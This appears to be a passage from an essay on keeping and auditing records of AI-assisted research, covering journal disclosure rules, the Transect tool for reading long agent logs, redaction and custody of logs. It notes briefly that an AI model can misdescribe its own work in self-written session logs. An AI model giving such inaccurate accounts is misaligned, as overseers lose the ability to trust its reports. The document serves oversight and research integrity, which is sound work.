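### Journal and conference rules

Current rules mostly require authors to say what they used AI for. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use. Authors must disclose, for example, whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments or interpreted results. They don't have to submit logs or say how many attempts they discarded.

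The main track of another large AI conference, NeurIPS (2026), requires less. Authors have to describe their use of agents only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. They can submit up to 100 megabytes of supplementary files, enough for many text logs, but reviewers don't have to read them.

NeurIPS asks authors, in the computing resources section of its paper checklist, to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance because of failed experiments left out of the paper. A large gap would give a reviewer a reason to ask about other candidates. However, authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify it, and this is generally not a reason for rejection.

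The closest rule to a selection record predates research agents. The *Reproducibility* page for IJCAI, also an AI conference, has a checklist item on the number and range of values tried for each setting and the criterion for choosing the final one. IJCAI expects this information for its top reproducibility rating. But authors don't have to submit the form, and a count of values for each setting can still leave out repeated runs with the same values.

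Journal publishers also differ in what they ask researchers to record. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* tells authors to describe in the methods section how they used AI in their research. Its template for disclosing AI used in writing covers only the tool and the reason for using it. Frontiers goes further in *Stay traceable*, which advises researchers to save prompts, model versions and dates, and to be ready to share them.

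Frontiers also suggests asking the AI to write a log at the end of each session. This is a weak substitute for the transcript, because a model can misdescribe its own work. Frontiers warns that models gradually forget earlier instructions in long conversations, so the log could be least reliable about how the work began.

Records can also protect honest authors. The position paper track at NeurIPS (2026) lets authors use AI in their research, but people must write the paper itself, using AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes to the main text. Its organisers decided to ask for evidence of substantial human engagement on 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total, with rejection without review as a possible penalty. Even an author who had written every word might struggle to provide that evidence without saved drafts.

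### Reading a 13-million-token log

Even a complete log is little use if nobody has time to read it. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for following long agent runs. They demonstrate it on an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, which had to research a machine learning problem and write a paper. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them all.

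*Transect* puts the run on a timeline numbered by the lead agent's outputs. Some of its scanners copy facts from the log, such as when a person sent a message or how many tokens each step used. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing, using categories the overseer defines. Each label links to the original passage, so the overseer can check it.

In this run, only two of the lead agent's 580 outputs received the label "hypothesising". Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three-quarters of the tokens. Each output received only one main label, so the count may miss some hypothesising, which could lead an overseer to underestimate how much effort the agent spent on new ideas.

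Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but the model could make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with independent human ones, and say that such a comparison would be necessary to establish whether the model's labels are right.

An overseer looking for cherry-picking could add a scanner that lists every evaluation on the test data, with its time and score. If the log stores scores in a fixed field, the scanner needs no language model and could reduce millions of tokens to a short table. If the scores are scattered through the agent's prose, the overseer has to trust another model to find them.

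The overseer can cherry-pick too, by trying different categories or labelling models until the agent looks guilty. Pilditch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original transcripts, the choice of runs, the labelling settings, the analysis code and the results, which together form a provenance record for the audit.

### Publication or confidential inspection

If researchers publish the whole record, anyone can check it, including critics they would never have invited. But the tutoring log could contain children's marks and their families' incomes, and a company's prompts and training methods may be trade secrets. A security research log could contain a working attack on software that people still use, and a biology log could contain instructions for making something dangerous.

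Binkyte and colleagues suggest giving different people different parts of the record. A reviewer might receive a summary of the settings and the fingerprints of the files, while a trusted auditor receives redacted logs. But fingerprints don't hide short values. Anyone could compute the fingerprint of every possible mark from 0 to 100 and find the match, so the software should add a secret random string to each value before fingerprinting it.

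Redaction also gives a dishonest researcher a way to remove the evidence. The auditor should be able to choose some redacted passages and see the originals, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

The most useful fields for detecting cherry-picking are often the least sensitive. A table of the 20 tutoring analyses, with their estimates, p-values and the rule for choosing between them, would fit on a page and need not identify any pupil. Journals could require authors to publish a table like this and keep the transcripts available for inspection. A company might still object that the number of training runs reveals its spending or strategy. An auditor could then check the count and publish only a conclusion.

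Confidential inspection requires readers to trust the auditor, and somebody has to pay for it. Journals lack the legal powers that make FDA inspections effective, although they can refuse to publish a paper. Randomly auditing a small share of papers would cost much less than checking every paper's log, and would still give all authors a reason to keep a log.

Binkyte and colleagues cite research showing that people trust authors less once those authors disclose using AI. A voluntary scheme could therefore penalise the most open researchers. If every author had to provide the table, readers would be less likely to treat a long list of attempts as a sign of wrongdoing.

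### Who should hold the log

Researchers need the log for their daily work, but they also have the most reason to change it. Outside timestamps on a hash chain can reveal later edits but can't restore deleted records. It would be safer to also send an encrypted copy to an independent archive during the work, where the researcher couldn't alter or withdraw it. The archive couldn't read the copy by itself, but a research integrity office could keep a spare key for use under conditions agreed at the start.

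A journal is a poor custodian of the records for most of a project, because it normally receives nothing until the authors submit the paper. The model's provider has records from the beginning, but only of calls to its own models, and customers may want it to delete their prompts as soon as possible. The provider can help most by keeping a basic usage record that an auditor can compare with the researcher's log.

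This separation disappears when an AI company studies its own model on its own computers. In the invented audit, the company could have controlled both the list of 40 runs and the list of 46. An outside auditor would need direct access to the system that assigns jobs to machines and would have to confirm that the company had disclosed all its machines, perhaps by checking purchase and electricity records.
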